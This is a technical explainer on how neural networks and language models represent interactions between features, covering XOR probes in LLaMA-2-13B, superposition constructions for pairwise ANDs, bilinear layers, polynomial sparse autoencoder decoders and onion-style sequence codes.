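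## Conjunctions and exclusive-ors of binary features

The codes for roles and fillers bind by multiplying vectors. With binary features, a network can also multiply the features' values. The product ab is the conjunction "a AND b", because it is 1 when a and b are both present and 0 otherwise. When ab = 1, the interaction vector w is added to the representation. The same formula extends to any number of features.

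### The interactions of n features

With three features, any representation has the form

h(a,b,c) = w₀ + a·w_a + b·w_b + c·w_c + ab·w_ab + ac·w_ac + bc·w_bc + abc·w_abc

where the eight vectors are:

| Features in the product | Vector | In the additive model? |
|---|---|---|
| none | w₀ = h000 | yes |
| a | w_a = h100 − h000 | yes |
| b | w_b = h010 − h000 | yes |
| c | w_c = h001 − h000 | yes |
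| a, b | w_ab = h110 − h100 − h010 + h000 | no |
| a, c | w_ac = h101 − h100 − h001 + h000 | no |
| b, c | w_bc = h011 − h010 − h001 + h000 | no |
| a, b, c | w_abc = h111 − h110 − h101 − h011 + h100 + h010 + h001 − h000 | no |

For n features the formula is

h(a₁, …, aₙ) = Σ w_S · Π aᵢ

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ subsets S of the features and the product over the features in S. To find w_S, take the representation with exactly the features in S present and subtract the vectors of all smaller subsets of S. The additive model keeps the base state and one vector per feature, or 1 + n of the 2ⁿ vectors. With 20 features, that is 21 out of 1,048,576. Adding all the pairwise interactions would bring the number to 211.

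### One product behind AND, OR and exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two features, written XOR, is 1 when exactly one of them is present. In the same notation,

- a AND b = ab
- a OR b = a + b − ab
- a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

AND, OR and XOR all contain the product ab, multiplied by 1, −1 and −2 respectively. If a network stores any one of them along a new direction, the interaction vector w lies along that direction, so the three differ only in their linear parts and in the scale and sign of w. A probe that can read a and b can supply the linear part itself, so a successful XOR probe doesn't show that the network computed XOR rather than AND or OR.

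A linear probe can separate two pairs of points exactly when the line segment joining one pair doesn't meet the segment joining the other. For XOR, one segment joins h10 to h01 and the other joins h00 to h11. Their midpoints differ by w/2. When w = 0, the segments are the diagonals of a parallelogram and cross at their midpoints, so no linear probe can work. If u and v are not multiples of each other and w lies outside the plane they span, h11 is off the plane that contains the other three points, so the segments cannot meet and some probe always works. When w lies within the plane spanned by u and v, the result depends on w. If w = −u − v, a probe succeeds because h11 coincides with h00. If w = u, the segments still cross, so no probe works.

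In the conjunctive code for coloured shapes, the probe x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ gives 4 for the red square and the blue circle and 0 for the other two. If the third unit reached only 0.1 for the red circle instead of 4, the probe would need a weight of −80 on that unit, which would multiply any noise in it by 80. A tiny w is therefore enough to separate the four means, but w must be large compared with the noise to separate individual inputs. A probe's accuracy on XOR should be compared with 75 per cent rather than 50, because a probe for OR gets three of the four cases right.

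### Exclusive-ors in a language model

Rohin Shah suggested that a language model that linearly represents two features may also linearly represent their XOR, even when it has no obvious reason to use it. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, set out to refute this and ended up agreeing. Shah made the claim about only one experimental setting, but Marks tested a general version for arbitrary features.

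The inputs were about 3,000 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", half of them negated. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and recorded LLaMA-2-13B's residual stream after layer 14 at the final full stop. Marks then trained linear probes on 80 per cent of the statements, and tested them on the others, to detect three features (the name Alice, the word "not", and whether the statement was true) and their XORs. In every case Marks examined, the XOR probes were perfect or nearly so. They even worked for "Alice" XOR "not", which has no natural meaning. They also worked when the inputs were random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

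In one control, Marks subtracted the average state of each group, negated and plain, from the states of the statements in that group. Probes could then no longer detect "not", but they could still detect its XOR with "Alice". This requires that changing Bob to Alice move the state one way along the probe's direction in plain statements and the opposite way in negated ones, which an additive code cannot produce.

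In another control, Marks shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", since the same word still produces the same embedding, but their accuracy on the XOR did not exceed 75 per cent. The interaction therefore seemed to depend on what the model had learned.

Comments under the post cast some doubt on whether the finding holds for arbitrary features. One commenter tested the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model. Probes were over 90 per cent accurate on each feature but reached at most 75 per cent on the XOR, though the commenter had low confidence in this result. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, probes exceeded 75 per cent only in the last layer and at one point in training. Another objection was that the dataset was small. Some probes had scored well below 50 per cent because the training and test statements were not independent,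 so Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs to check this.

The claim also cannot hold for XORs of many features at once. N features have about 2ᴺ XORs, counting those of three or more features. Another commenter proved that making all of them linearly readable takes roughly 2^(N/2) dimensions, whatever function computes the representation. The residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, enough for at most 24 features. Pairwise XORs need far fewer dimensions, since 24 features have only 276 of them.

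### What this means for probes that must generalise

Suppose someone trains a probe for a on data where b is always absent. On that data, a XOR b equals a, so the probe cannot distinguish them. Let the state have one coordinate that is +λ or −λ depending on a, and another that is +μ or −μ depending on a XOR b. The training examples are then (λ, μ) and (−λ, −μ), and a standard probe learns the direction (λ, μ). Its scores are:

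- b absent: ±(λ² + μ²)
- b present: ±(λ² − μ²), because the XOR coordinate has changed sign

If λ = μ, the second score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. Marks pointed out that if this were typical, linear probes would fail completely whenever a feature that was constant in training changed. In practice they often generalise reasonably well. In the same experiments, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, though one trained on plain statements did less well on negated ones.

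The most likely explanation is that λ is larger than μ. With λ = 2 and μ = 1, the scores fall from ±5 to ±3 and every answer is still correct. Marks's data supports this explanation. Of the directions along which the states varied most, the first was "not" and the third was "Alice", while their XOR began to appear only from the sixth.

Even so, a weak XOR makes the probe less reliable in the new setting. Shah saw this as an ordinary spurious correlation, in which the unwanted feature happens to be an XOR. Marks replied that the usual remedy, balancing the training data, is hopeless if the unwanted features include every Boolean function of the other features.

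### Why the exclusive-ors might be there

The model may compute these XORs because it uses them. Shah noted that "not" acts like an XOR in these statements, because it reverses whether the rest of the sentence is true. Another commenter suggested that early layers compute many combinations before the network has computed which ones later layers will need. If so, unused XORs should become rarer when training rewards sparse activity. Neither suggestion explains what specific use the model would have for the XOR of "true" and "banana".

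Alternatively, the XORs may be a by-product of non-linear layers. Consider four ReLU neurons that read a and b with weights (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1):

| Features present | Outputs of the four neurons | First two minus last two |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| only a | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0 |
| only b | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| both | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 2 |

The last column reads a AND b, although no one designed any of these neurons to compute it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair readable in the same way, by adding the neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracting the rest. This works only if few features are active. If other features added 10 to the input of every neuron in the example, every ReLU would pass its input unchanged,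 and the reading for "both" would be 13 + 7 − 11 − 9 = 0.

Marks rejected this explanation because the shuffled model had no readable XOR. That evidence isn't decisive, because the probes had about 2,400 training examples in 5,120 dimensions, so they could fit any training labels perfectly and may have missed a faint signal. A commenter also found that random ReLU layers do produce readable XORs if the input contains many copies of each feature, as is common in transformers.

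A related suggestion is that features compete for attention within the model. An attention head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so a head that copies both a and b may write a more weakly when b is present. The vector for a then depends slightly on b, which makes w small but not zero. This fits the low variance that Marks measured along XOR directions, but the first explanation fits it too, since a model might devote less of its capacity to a less useful feature.

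Marks leaned towards a third view, in which the interaction comes from the data. If a is "first name is Michael" and b is "last name is Jordan", it is useful for a model to represent their conjunction because it refers to a famous person. For arbitrary features, a probe might combine many weaker signals, each from a useful feature slightly correlated with a AND b. Marks found it puzzling that such signals would add up to nearly perfect accuracy.

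Later work on a toy problem clarified how a by-product could arise in a trained network. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks with one hidden layer to output the AND of every pair of inputs. The weights from each input to the neurons mostly took one of two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, in no recognisable pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their outputs are:

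| Class (weights for a and b) | Neither | Only b | Only a | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁ (0.1, −0.25) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B₂ (−0.25, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C (−0.25, −0.25) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) gives AND, and (B₁ + B₂ − 2C)/0.15 gives XOR. A network trained only on conjunctions therefore makes exclusive-ors readable too. Newgas's earlier forum post, *Computational superposition in a toy model of the U-AND*, proposed this as an answer to Marks's puzzle. This proposal explains why an XOR would be readable wherever a network computes some other interaction between the same features. It is still unclear why LLaMA-2-13B would compute any interaction between "Alice" and "not".

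### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon mixed selectivity. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to one variable, and a neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds to a weighted sum of several. If a neuron has non-linear mixed selectivity, its response also depends on how the variables combine, so a population of such neurons has a non-zero interaction vector.

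A linear readout can make more distinctions when the code is not purely additive. The four combinations of two features can be divided into two labelled groups in 16 ways. In an additive code, the four points lie in a plane, and a linear readout can produce 14 of these divisions, all except XOR and its opposite. If w points out of the plane, the readout can produce all 16. The difference grows quickly with the number of features. With three, a linear readout can produce 104 of the 256 divisions from an additive code, and all 256 if the eight vectors are linearly independent.

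The review *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes evidence from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. The population code had more dimensions when single neurons responded to non-linear mixtures of conditions than when they responded to one condition or a linear mixture. According to *Neural population coding*, this lets later brain areas extract varied information by taking weighted sums.

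An interaction between a and b makes generalisation worse, for the same reason as in the example with λ and μ. A readout for a that has to work whether or not b is present benefits from a code in which a always makes the same change, and an interaction makes that change depend on b. But the two aims are compatible if the interaction is smaller than the main effects and larger than the noise, as with λ = 2 and μ = 1.

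Recordings from the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex are consistent with this account. According to *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, many neurons there were selective for single task variables, fewer for interactions between two, and fewer still for interactions between three. In a model of the same task, adding noise reduced the most complex kinds of selectivity fastest.

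Non-linear mixing may also be useful when no readout needs the extra distinctions. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that it makes codes more reliable whatever the task. For example, a code could have one unit for a, one for b and one for a XOR b. Its four valid patterns are 000, 101, 011 and 110. Flipping any one unit gives an invalid pattern, so a later stage could detect the error. With only the units for a and b, a single flip turns one valid pattern into another. Error detection may also explain some apparently pointless XORs in language models, though neither Marks nor the commenters tested this.

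### Computing every AND with few neurons

One ReLU neuron can compute the conjunction of two binary features, and gated layers can multiply two values directly. But a layer that used a separate ReLU neuron for every useful conjunction would soon run out of neurons, since 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs.

Hänni and colleagues showed that a layer needs far fewer neurons if at most s features are active at once. Each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1. It therefore outputs the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none is active. To read a AND b, one averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both.

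For example, let there be 10,000 neurons, and let each subset contain any given feature with probability 0.05. About 25 neurons then contain both a and b. With three features active, the average readings are:

| Active features | Average reading for a AND b |
|---|---|
| a, b and one other | 1.05 |
| a and two others | 0.10 |
| three others | 0.01 |

With one neuron for every 50 pairs, a threshold of 0.5 usually gives the right answer because few of the 25 neurons contain another active feature. When 30 features are active, including a but not b, the average reading is 1.45. That is higher than the reading of 1 when a and b are the only active features, so no fixed threshold works for both cases.

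Large subsets cause more interference, but small ones leave too few neurons for each pair. Hänni and colleagues include each feature with probability log²m/√d, where m is the number of features and d is the number of neurons. Each pair then shares about log⁴m neurons regardless of the layer's width, but in a wider layer a shared neuron is less likely to also read a particular third feature.

Their standard for success is stricter than separability, since every reading must be within ε of 0 or 1 for every permitted input. Even when the original features are linearly separable, a single ReLU layer may be unable to make their conjunction linearly separable. For example, if a means x₁ > 0 and b means x₂ > 0, and the inputs can lie anywhere in a square around the origin, a line separates the inputs with and without each feature. But no single ReLU layer makes a AND b linearly separable, because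 it would have to pull apart points that are arbitrarily close together.

The required width depends on how the input features are represented. If each feature has its own input unit, a width proportional to log⁸m/ε² is enough. If the features are already in superposition, the one-layer theorem gives a width of about √m for fixed s and ε, ignoring powers of log m. The m^(2/3) in the paper's abstract is for deep networks. Errors grow from layer to layer in these networks, so Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers to reduce them. Correction layers of width d can handle about d^(3/2) features, so m features need a width of about m^(2/3). For a million features, that is 10,000, before logarithmic factors and a factor of s².

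Those factors are large at realistic sizes. For 1,000 features, log⁸m is about 5 million with natural logarithms, ten times the number of pairs. The theorems therefore describe how the required layer size grows for very large m. They don't guarantee a reduction at ordinary sizes, although the example above shows that one is possible with a looser tolerance.

Trained networks find a different solution. With 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and three active inputs, Newgas's networks connected every neuron to every input with a substantial weight, whereas the construction by Hänni and colleagues sets most weights to zero. This happened even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own. Newgas estimates that the variance of the errors is proportional to s²/d for the dense solution. The same estimate for the sparse one gives about s/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so the dense solution is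 better when s is small compared with √d. From about ten active inputs, the networks began to learn other solutions, especially when they had no more neurons than inputs. Some then output 0.4(a + b) for each pair, which is purely additive.

These results give the number of neurons but not the number of weights needed to read the answers. In the example with 1,000 features, each of the 499,500 ANDs has its own readout vector, and a later layer that uses many of these ANDs has to store their vectors in some form. Newgas quotes a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit that computing m′ pairwise ANDs takes on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons and m′·log²m′ parameters. Merely representing m′ features takes far fewer neurons. Apollo Research found a similar limit when fitting many small networks into one large network. The number that fit depends on their total number of parameters, not their number of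 neurons.

### Readable interactions and used ones

Random layers make every pairwise AND readable before any training, so a readable conjunction or XOR is weak evidence that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain Marks's findings, and they warn that even a direction that explains 80 per cent of the variance may play no part in the computation. Wattenberg and Viégas also saw Marks's result as a possible basis for vector codes that bind features by XOR. Such a code would require later layers to use the XORs, but Marks's experiments measured only whether probes could read them.

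Experiments on animals can compare the XOR information in neurons with behaviour. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a navigation task in which the rewarded direction depended on the XOR of two cues. In the retrosplenial cortex of mice, the XOR information per cell was 86 per cent lower on trials where the animal chose wrongly. This suggests that the choice depends on the information, but an earlier lapse could have caused both the reduced information and the error.

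One can directly test whether a language model uses the interaction w by replacing the state when a and b are both present with its additive prediction, which removes w. Even if the output changes as a hypothesis predicts, the test cannot show whether later computation uses AND, OR or XOR, since removing w removes the product from all three. If the output stays the same, the model may have ignored the interaction, or a later layer may have computed it again from a and b.

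## Multiplication in layers and in sparse autoencoders

A ReLU neuron produces the product ab only indirectly. Transformers also multiply directly in their attention heads and, in most current language models, in their feed-forward layers.

### Where a transformer multiplies

The output of an attention head at token i is

Σ αᵢⱼVxⱼ, where the sum runs over the tokens j that token i can attend to

Here xⱼ is the state of token j, V is a learned matrix, and the weights αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. This would be a plain weighted sum if the weights were fixed, but the head computes them from the states, using the inner product of linear projections of xᵢ and xⱼ. A feature that affects the weight therefore multiplies whatever token j contributes. Suppose Vxⱼ is a vector f when feature b is present and 0 otherwise, and αᵢⱼ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when feature a is present. Then h00 = h10 = 0,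 h01 = 0.5f and h11 = 0.9f, so the interaction is w = 0.4f, which increases the contribution along f but adds no new direction.

A feed-forward layer processes each token's state separately. According to *Prox* (2026), gated linear units have largely replaced the ReLU and the similar GELU function in these layers, and the most widely used kind is SwiGLU:

FFN(x) = W_down(W_up x ∗ SiLU(W_gate x)), with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

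From here on, ∗ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit in a SwiGLU layer computes two linear functions of the same state, y and z, and outputs y·SiLU(z). This output is close to the product yz when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is very negative. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU.

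### The cross term of a bilinear layer

Leaving out SiLU gives a bilinear layer, which is much easier to analyse:

g(x) = (Px) ∗ (Qx)

Let u and v be the vectors that features a and b add to the layer's input. The input is additive, but the output is not:

g(u + v) = Pu∗Qu + Pv∗Qv + (Pu∗Qv + Pv∗Qu)

The first two terms are g(u) and g(v), the outputs for each feature alone. The bracket is a cross term that appears only when both features are present, so it is the output's interaction vector w.

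For a numerical example, let u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1), P = [1 0 / 1 1] and Q = [0 1 / 1 −1]. Then:

| Input | Px | Qx | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| v | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| u + v | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The outputs for u and v separately add up to (0, 0), so w = (1, 0). The first unit computes a AND b. The second unit also multiplies two readings, but its output for u + v equals the sum of its separate outputs, 1 and −1. So a layer that multiplies need not produce an interaction between a given pair of features.

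Other active features do not change w. If the input is x₀ + u + v, the only terms that contain both u and v are still Pu∗Qv and Pv∗Qu. ReLU layers lack this property, as the earlier example with four neurons showed. A single bilinear layer produces no interactions among three features, because each term multiplies at most two. These statements are only approximate in real transformers, because SiLU adds another nonlinearity and the model rescales each state before the layer.

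Like any later step, multiplication cannot restore a binding that a sum has already lost. If P reads colours and Q reads shapes, the sum of two coloured shapes gives every pairing of colour with shape:

(red + blue) ∗ (circle + square) = red∗circle + red∗square + blue∗circle + blue∗square

To record the right pairs, the layer has to multiply while the two objects are still separate, for example in different tokens.

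### Reading interactions from the weights

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used this algebra to find interactions from the weights alone. For any chosen direction in the layer's output, the reading along that direction is xᵀMx, where the matrix M has one entry for each pair of inputs. M can always be made symmetric without changing the result, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ of length one with real eigenvalues λᵢ, and

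xᵀMx = Σ λᵢ(eᵢ · x)²

In the example above, the first unit computes x₁x₂. Its matrix is M = [0 ½ / ½ 0], which has one eigenvector along (1, 1) with eigenvalue ½ and one along (1, −1) with eigenvalue −½. The sum is therefore

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

With only one feature present, the two terms are ¼ and −¼ and cancel. With both present, they are 1 and 0.

Pearce and colleagues found almost the same pattern in a six-layer, 33-million-parameter language model they had trained on simple stories. They trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of its feed-forward layers and rewrote the weights in terms of the autoencoders' features. One output feature responds to negations such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its strongest interactions are between input features for negation and input features that promote negative words. Neither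 kind interacts much with itself, so the output depends on both being present, as in an AND gate. The matrix for this output has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally and their contributions cancel, but adding a negation feature makes the positive contribution larger.

An estimate from these two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but simple interactions appear to be common more broadly. In three models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors predicted most output features with a correlation above 0.75, counting only inputs where the feature was active. But the result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one comparison, training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation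 from 0.17 to 0.59 and hardly changed its reconstruction error.

The method also works on images. In networks that classify handwritten digits, keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors for the digit 3 to construct patterns that, when added to other images, made the network misclassify them as 3s. Shuffled versions of the patterns had much less effect, which is direct evidence that the network uses these eigenvectors.

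A bilinear layer's weights specify every product exactly, so the form of the combination is known, but leading language models keep the SiLU. Removing it seems to raise the loss only slightly in small models. After the same number of passes through the story data, a bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, and the difference vanished when both had the same training time. Pearce and colleagues also gradually converted the feed-forward layers of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to bilinear ones. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had kept SwiGLU.

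### Product terms in the decoder

For models that nobody wants to retrain, one can put the products into the analysis tool instead. An ordinary sparse autoencoder takes a linear reading of the state for each entry in its dictionary, applies a ReLU and keeps only the largest results. This gives each feature a strength zᵢ, usually zero. Its decoder then reconstructs the state as a sum, b + Σ zᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the vector for feature i. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, kept the encoder but added products to the decoder:

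x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼpᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖtᵢⱼₖ

Each pair of features has a vector pᵢⱼ, and each triple has a vector tᵢⱼₖ. λ₂ and λ₃ are learned, and setting both to zero gives an ordinary decoder.

Learning these vectors separately would be hopeless. The dictionary has 16,384 features and therefore 134 million pairs, each of which would need 768 numbers for GPT-2 Small, the smallest model tested. PolySAE uses a low-rank factorisation instead:

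1. A matrix U turns the feature strengths into 64 numbers, sᵣ = Σ zᵢUᵢᵣ.
2. The decoder squares each of these numbers.
3. A second matrix, with columns cᵣ, turns the squares into a vector Σ sᵣ²cᵣ of the model's width.

Squaring sᵣ produces the products:

sᵣ² = Σ zᵢ²Uᵢᵣ² + 2 Σ zᵢzⱼUᵢᵣUⱼᵣ, where the second sum runs over pairs with i < j

The pair (i, j) therefore contributes 2zᵢzⱼ Σ UᵢᵣUⱼᵣcᵣ, before multiplication by λ₂. All 134 million pairs share the same 64 directions cᵣ, and the cubic term works the same way, with cubes in place of squares. The linear term uses the same matrix U, extended to 768 columns, so the whole autoencoder is about 3 per cent larger than an ordinary one. The formula also contains squares of single strengths, zᵢ², which let a feature's contribution change direction as the feature gets stronger. The quadratic term therefore captures some effects that are not interactions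 between features.

The paper's main example is the word "Starbucks" in a passage about coffee and beer. PolySAE activates one feature for "star" and one for "coffee", and the two interact strongly. The reconstruction is the sum of the two features' vectors and an interaction vector for the pair. On the same word, an ordinary sparse autoencoder activates a feature whose top words are "Apple" and "Google".

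Koromilas and colleagues argue that a linear decoder cannot distinguish the composition of "star" and "coffee" from their mere co-occurrence. But PolySAE's decoder also receives only the feature strengths zᵢ. If a text about a film star drinking coffee activated both features at one token as strongly as a mention of Starbucks does, the decoder would add the same "Starbucks" vector. The product of the two strengths indicates that both features are active, and it identifies the company only if they rarely occur together for other reasons.

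### How much the products helped

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE on one layer each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. The baselines were ordinary sparse autoencoders with the same 16,384 features, using three different rules for choosing which ones stay active. To measure how cleanly the features matched human categories, they used six classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. For each task they picked the single feature whose average strength differed most between the classes and trained a classifier on it. They scored the classifier with F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. They also reported how much the score rose with five features instead of one. Averaged over the three rules, the scores are:

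| Model | Ordinary, one feature | PolySAE, one feature | Ordinary, five features | PolySAE, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 87.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

PolySAE's average advantage is about 8 points with one feature and about 5.5 with five, so part of the gain comes from concentrating information in one feature when the ordinary autoencoder spreads it over several. In Gemma, the largest model, the advantage almost disappears. The distributions of feature strengths for different classes were also typically two to ten times further apart in PolySAE.

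PolySAE did not improve the reconstructions. Its squared error was higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and equal in two, and the differences were small. Replacing the model's state with either reconstruction had almost the same effect on the model's predictions. PolySAE can imitate an ordinary decoder exactly, so the slightly higher errors must come from training rather than from a limit of the formula. The classification scores use only the encoder's output, so the product terms helped indirectly, by changing which features the encoder learned. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the products absorb variation due to context, leaving each feature more focused.

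An ablation on GPT-2 Small started with a polynomial decoder without the low-rank restriction, which scored 76.0. Adding the restriction cut the decoder from 37.7 to 13.3 million parameters and lowered the score to 75.0. Requiring the columns of U to be perpendicular then raised it to 77.9. Using more than 64 shared directions for the products did not improve reconstruction further. However, all three versions have product terms. A linear decoder with the same factorisation and perpendicular columns would show how much of the gain comes from the products.

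### Co-occurrence and steering

Koromilas and colleagues tested whether the interaction weights only reflect which features often appear together, in which case they would add little to ordinary statistics. The length of each pair's interaction vector had a correlation of 0.06 with how often the two features were active at the same token. The ordinary autoencoder has no interaction weights, so they used the covariance of the two features' strengths instead, which had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence.

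Covariance is calculated from features being active together, so it almost has to correlate with co-occurrence, whereas the interaction weights are fixed parameters of the decoder. The correlation of 0.06 between these weights and co-occurrence rules out the idea that PolySAE simply gives frequent pairs larger weights, but random weights would also have a correlation near zero.

Koromilas and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to test whether the interactions are meaningful. They gave it the top words for both features and examples where the features occurred together, and had it score how well the examples matched the combined concept. Of 70,000 pairs with a noticeable interaction, 12 per cent scored above 0.9. They report no score for pairs with weak interactions, so it is unclear whether 12 per cent is high.

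The PolySAE paper also tested 27 combined concepts by steering GPT-2 Small, which means adding a vector to the model's state while it generates text. Across 324 cases (12 prompts per concept), steering with PolySAE's vectors moved the target word up the model's ranking of possible next words in 230 cases and down in three. PolySAE's vectors did better than the ordinary autoencoder's for 21 of the 27 concepts. For example, given a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, the features for "Canada" and "oil" led the model to write "Keystone XL".

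But the steering vector was dᵢ + dⱼ, the sum of the two features' vectors, without the interaction vector pᵢⱼ. The experiment shows that PolySAE learned more useful linear directions, at least for concepts taken from its own list of examples, and that GPT-2 can often produce a compound concept from an additive input, presumably because later layers combine the parts. It does not show whether GPT-2 uses the interaction vector, which could be tested by adding or removing only pᵢⱼ.

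### Multiplying coordinates instead of features

PolySAE multiplies features after the encoder has found them. The bilinear autoencoders that Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, describe multiply the model's state before it has been divided into features. Each latent, the counterpart of a dictionary entry's strength, is the product of two linear readings:

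fⱼ = (lⱼ · x)(rⱼ · x)

The autoencoder then reconstructs x ⊗ x, the table of all products of two coordinates, instead of x. For x = (x₁, x₂), the table contains x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂ twice. The autoencoder cannot distinguish x from −x, because the signs cancel in every product and both give the same table.

These autoencoders are good at finding features that occupy curved shapes. In Qwen3-0.6B, Dooms and Gauderis found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years and a triangle for different senses of "new". They inspected about 50 candidates and described most of the concepts as linear, though about half also showed some non-linear structure.

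*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compares latents of increasing complexity on a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. The simplest latents square a single linear projection, and more complex ones sum several squares. More complex latents reconstructed the table of products better in every layer tested. Autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties agreed on only 15 to 50 per cent of individual latents, but the subspaces they covered matched by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. Individual latents are therefore a poor guide to how the model divides up information. Both papers leave causal tests to future work.

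Products in x ⊗ x aren't evidence that the model multiplied anything. If x = au + bv, the features combine additively and w = 0, yet

x ⊗ x = a²(u ⊗ u) + b²(v ⊗ v) + ab(u ⊗ v + v ⊗ u)

The product ab appears because the analysis squared the state. PolySAE avoids this problem by reconstructing x itself, so its products are useful only where the sum of the features' vectors does not fully reconstruct x.

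### Product terms or a larger dictionary

When a decoder with products fits better than a linear one of the same size, the linear dictionary has missed some structure that a larger one might capture. If the interaction vector for "star" and "coffee" is w, a linear dictionary can store w as a third entry that is active only when both others are. For features that are either present or absent, the two decoders then give exactly the same reconstruction. Because a sparse autoencoder is trained to keep few features active, it may even store star + coffee + w as a single entry for Starbucks instead of the separate parts, just as it may split one feature into several for different contexts.

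The main argument for products is therefore that they need fewer dictionary entries. A linear dictionary needs another entry for every compound, while PolySAE builds all compounds from 64 shared directions. Koromilas and colleagues varied the number of features from about 2,000 to 16,000, and PolySAE still did better at classification, most clearly when many features were active at once. Widening the ordinary dictionary within this range did not close the gap. The researchers count at least 8,550 interpretable compounds in PolySAE, so a fairer comparison would give the ordinary autoencoder at least that many extra entries.

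Graded feature strengths could provide a sharper test than features that are only present or absent. When zᵢ and zⱼ are each 0 or 1, the product zᵢzⱼ equals ReLU(zᵢ + zⱼ − 1). If both strengths are 2, the product is 4 and the ReLU gives 3. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the ReLU gives 0. Measuring how the component along w grows with both strengths would show which rule fits better.

Even a perfect fit to the product would not show that the network had multiplied. GPT-2 Small and the two Pythia models, where PolySAE helped most, have no gated layers. Their feed-forward layers use GELU, which is close to z/2 + 0.4z² for small z, so a neuron whose input is a weighted sum of two features produces an approximate product by squaring that sum. An attention head could produce one by changing its attention weights, or the model could have learned a vector for "Starbucks" from its spelling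 without combining "star" and "coffee". To distinguish these explanations, one would have to find the layer where w first appears and vary each of its inputs separately. For a single layer of Pearce and colleagues' bilinear models, one can read the answer from the weights, which is a good reason to study these models even though few people use them.

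## Composition by scaling and by rotation

A role matrix can be as simple as a number that shortens a vector or a rotation that turns it. Trained networks appear to use both operations. These also come up in the dispute over the linear representation hypothesis, but they contradict different parts of the hypothesis.

### Position as magnitude

A network could store a sequence by adding the first token's vector at full length, the second at 0.4 times its length, the third at 0.16 times, and so on. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network reads it by peeling off one layer at a time. Let a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1). The sequence b, c, b then has the code

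b + 0.4c + 0.16b = (0, 1.16, 0.4)

To read the sequence back, the network

1. finds that the second entry is the largest, outputs b and subtracts b, which leaves (0, 0.16, 0.4);
2. finds that the third entry is now the largest, outputs c and subtracts 0.4c, which leaves (0, 0.16, 0);
3. outputs b, the only token left.

Peeling works as long as each layer is larger than all the later ones combined. With a factor of 0.4, the later layers add up to at most 0.67 times the current one, and any factor below 0.5 would also work. In practice, numerical precision limits the length of the sequence.

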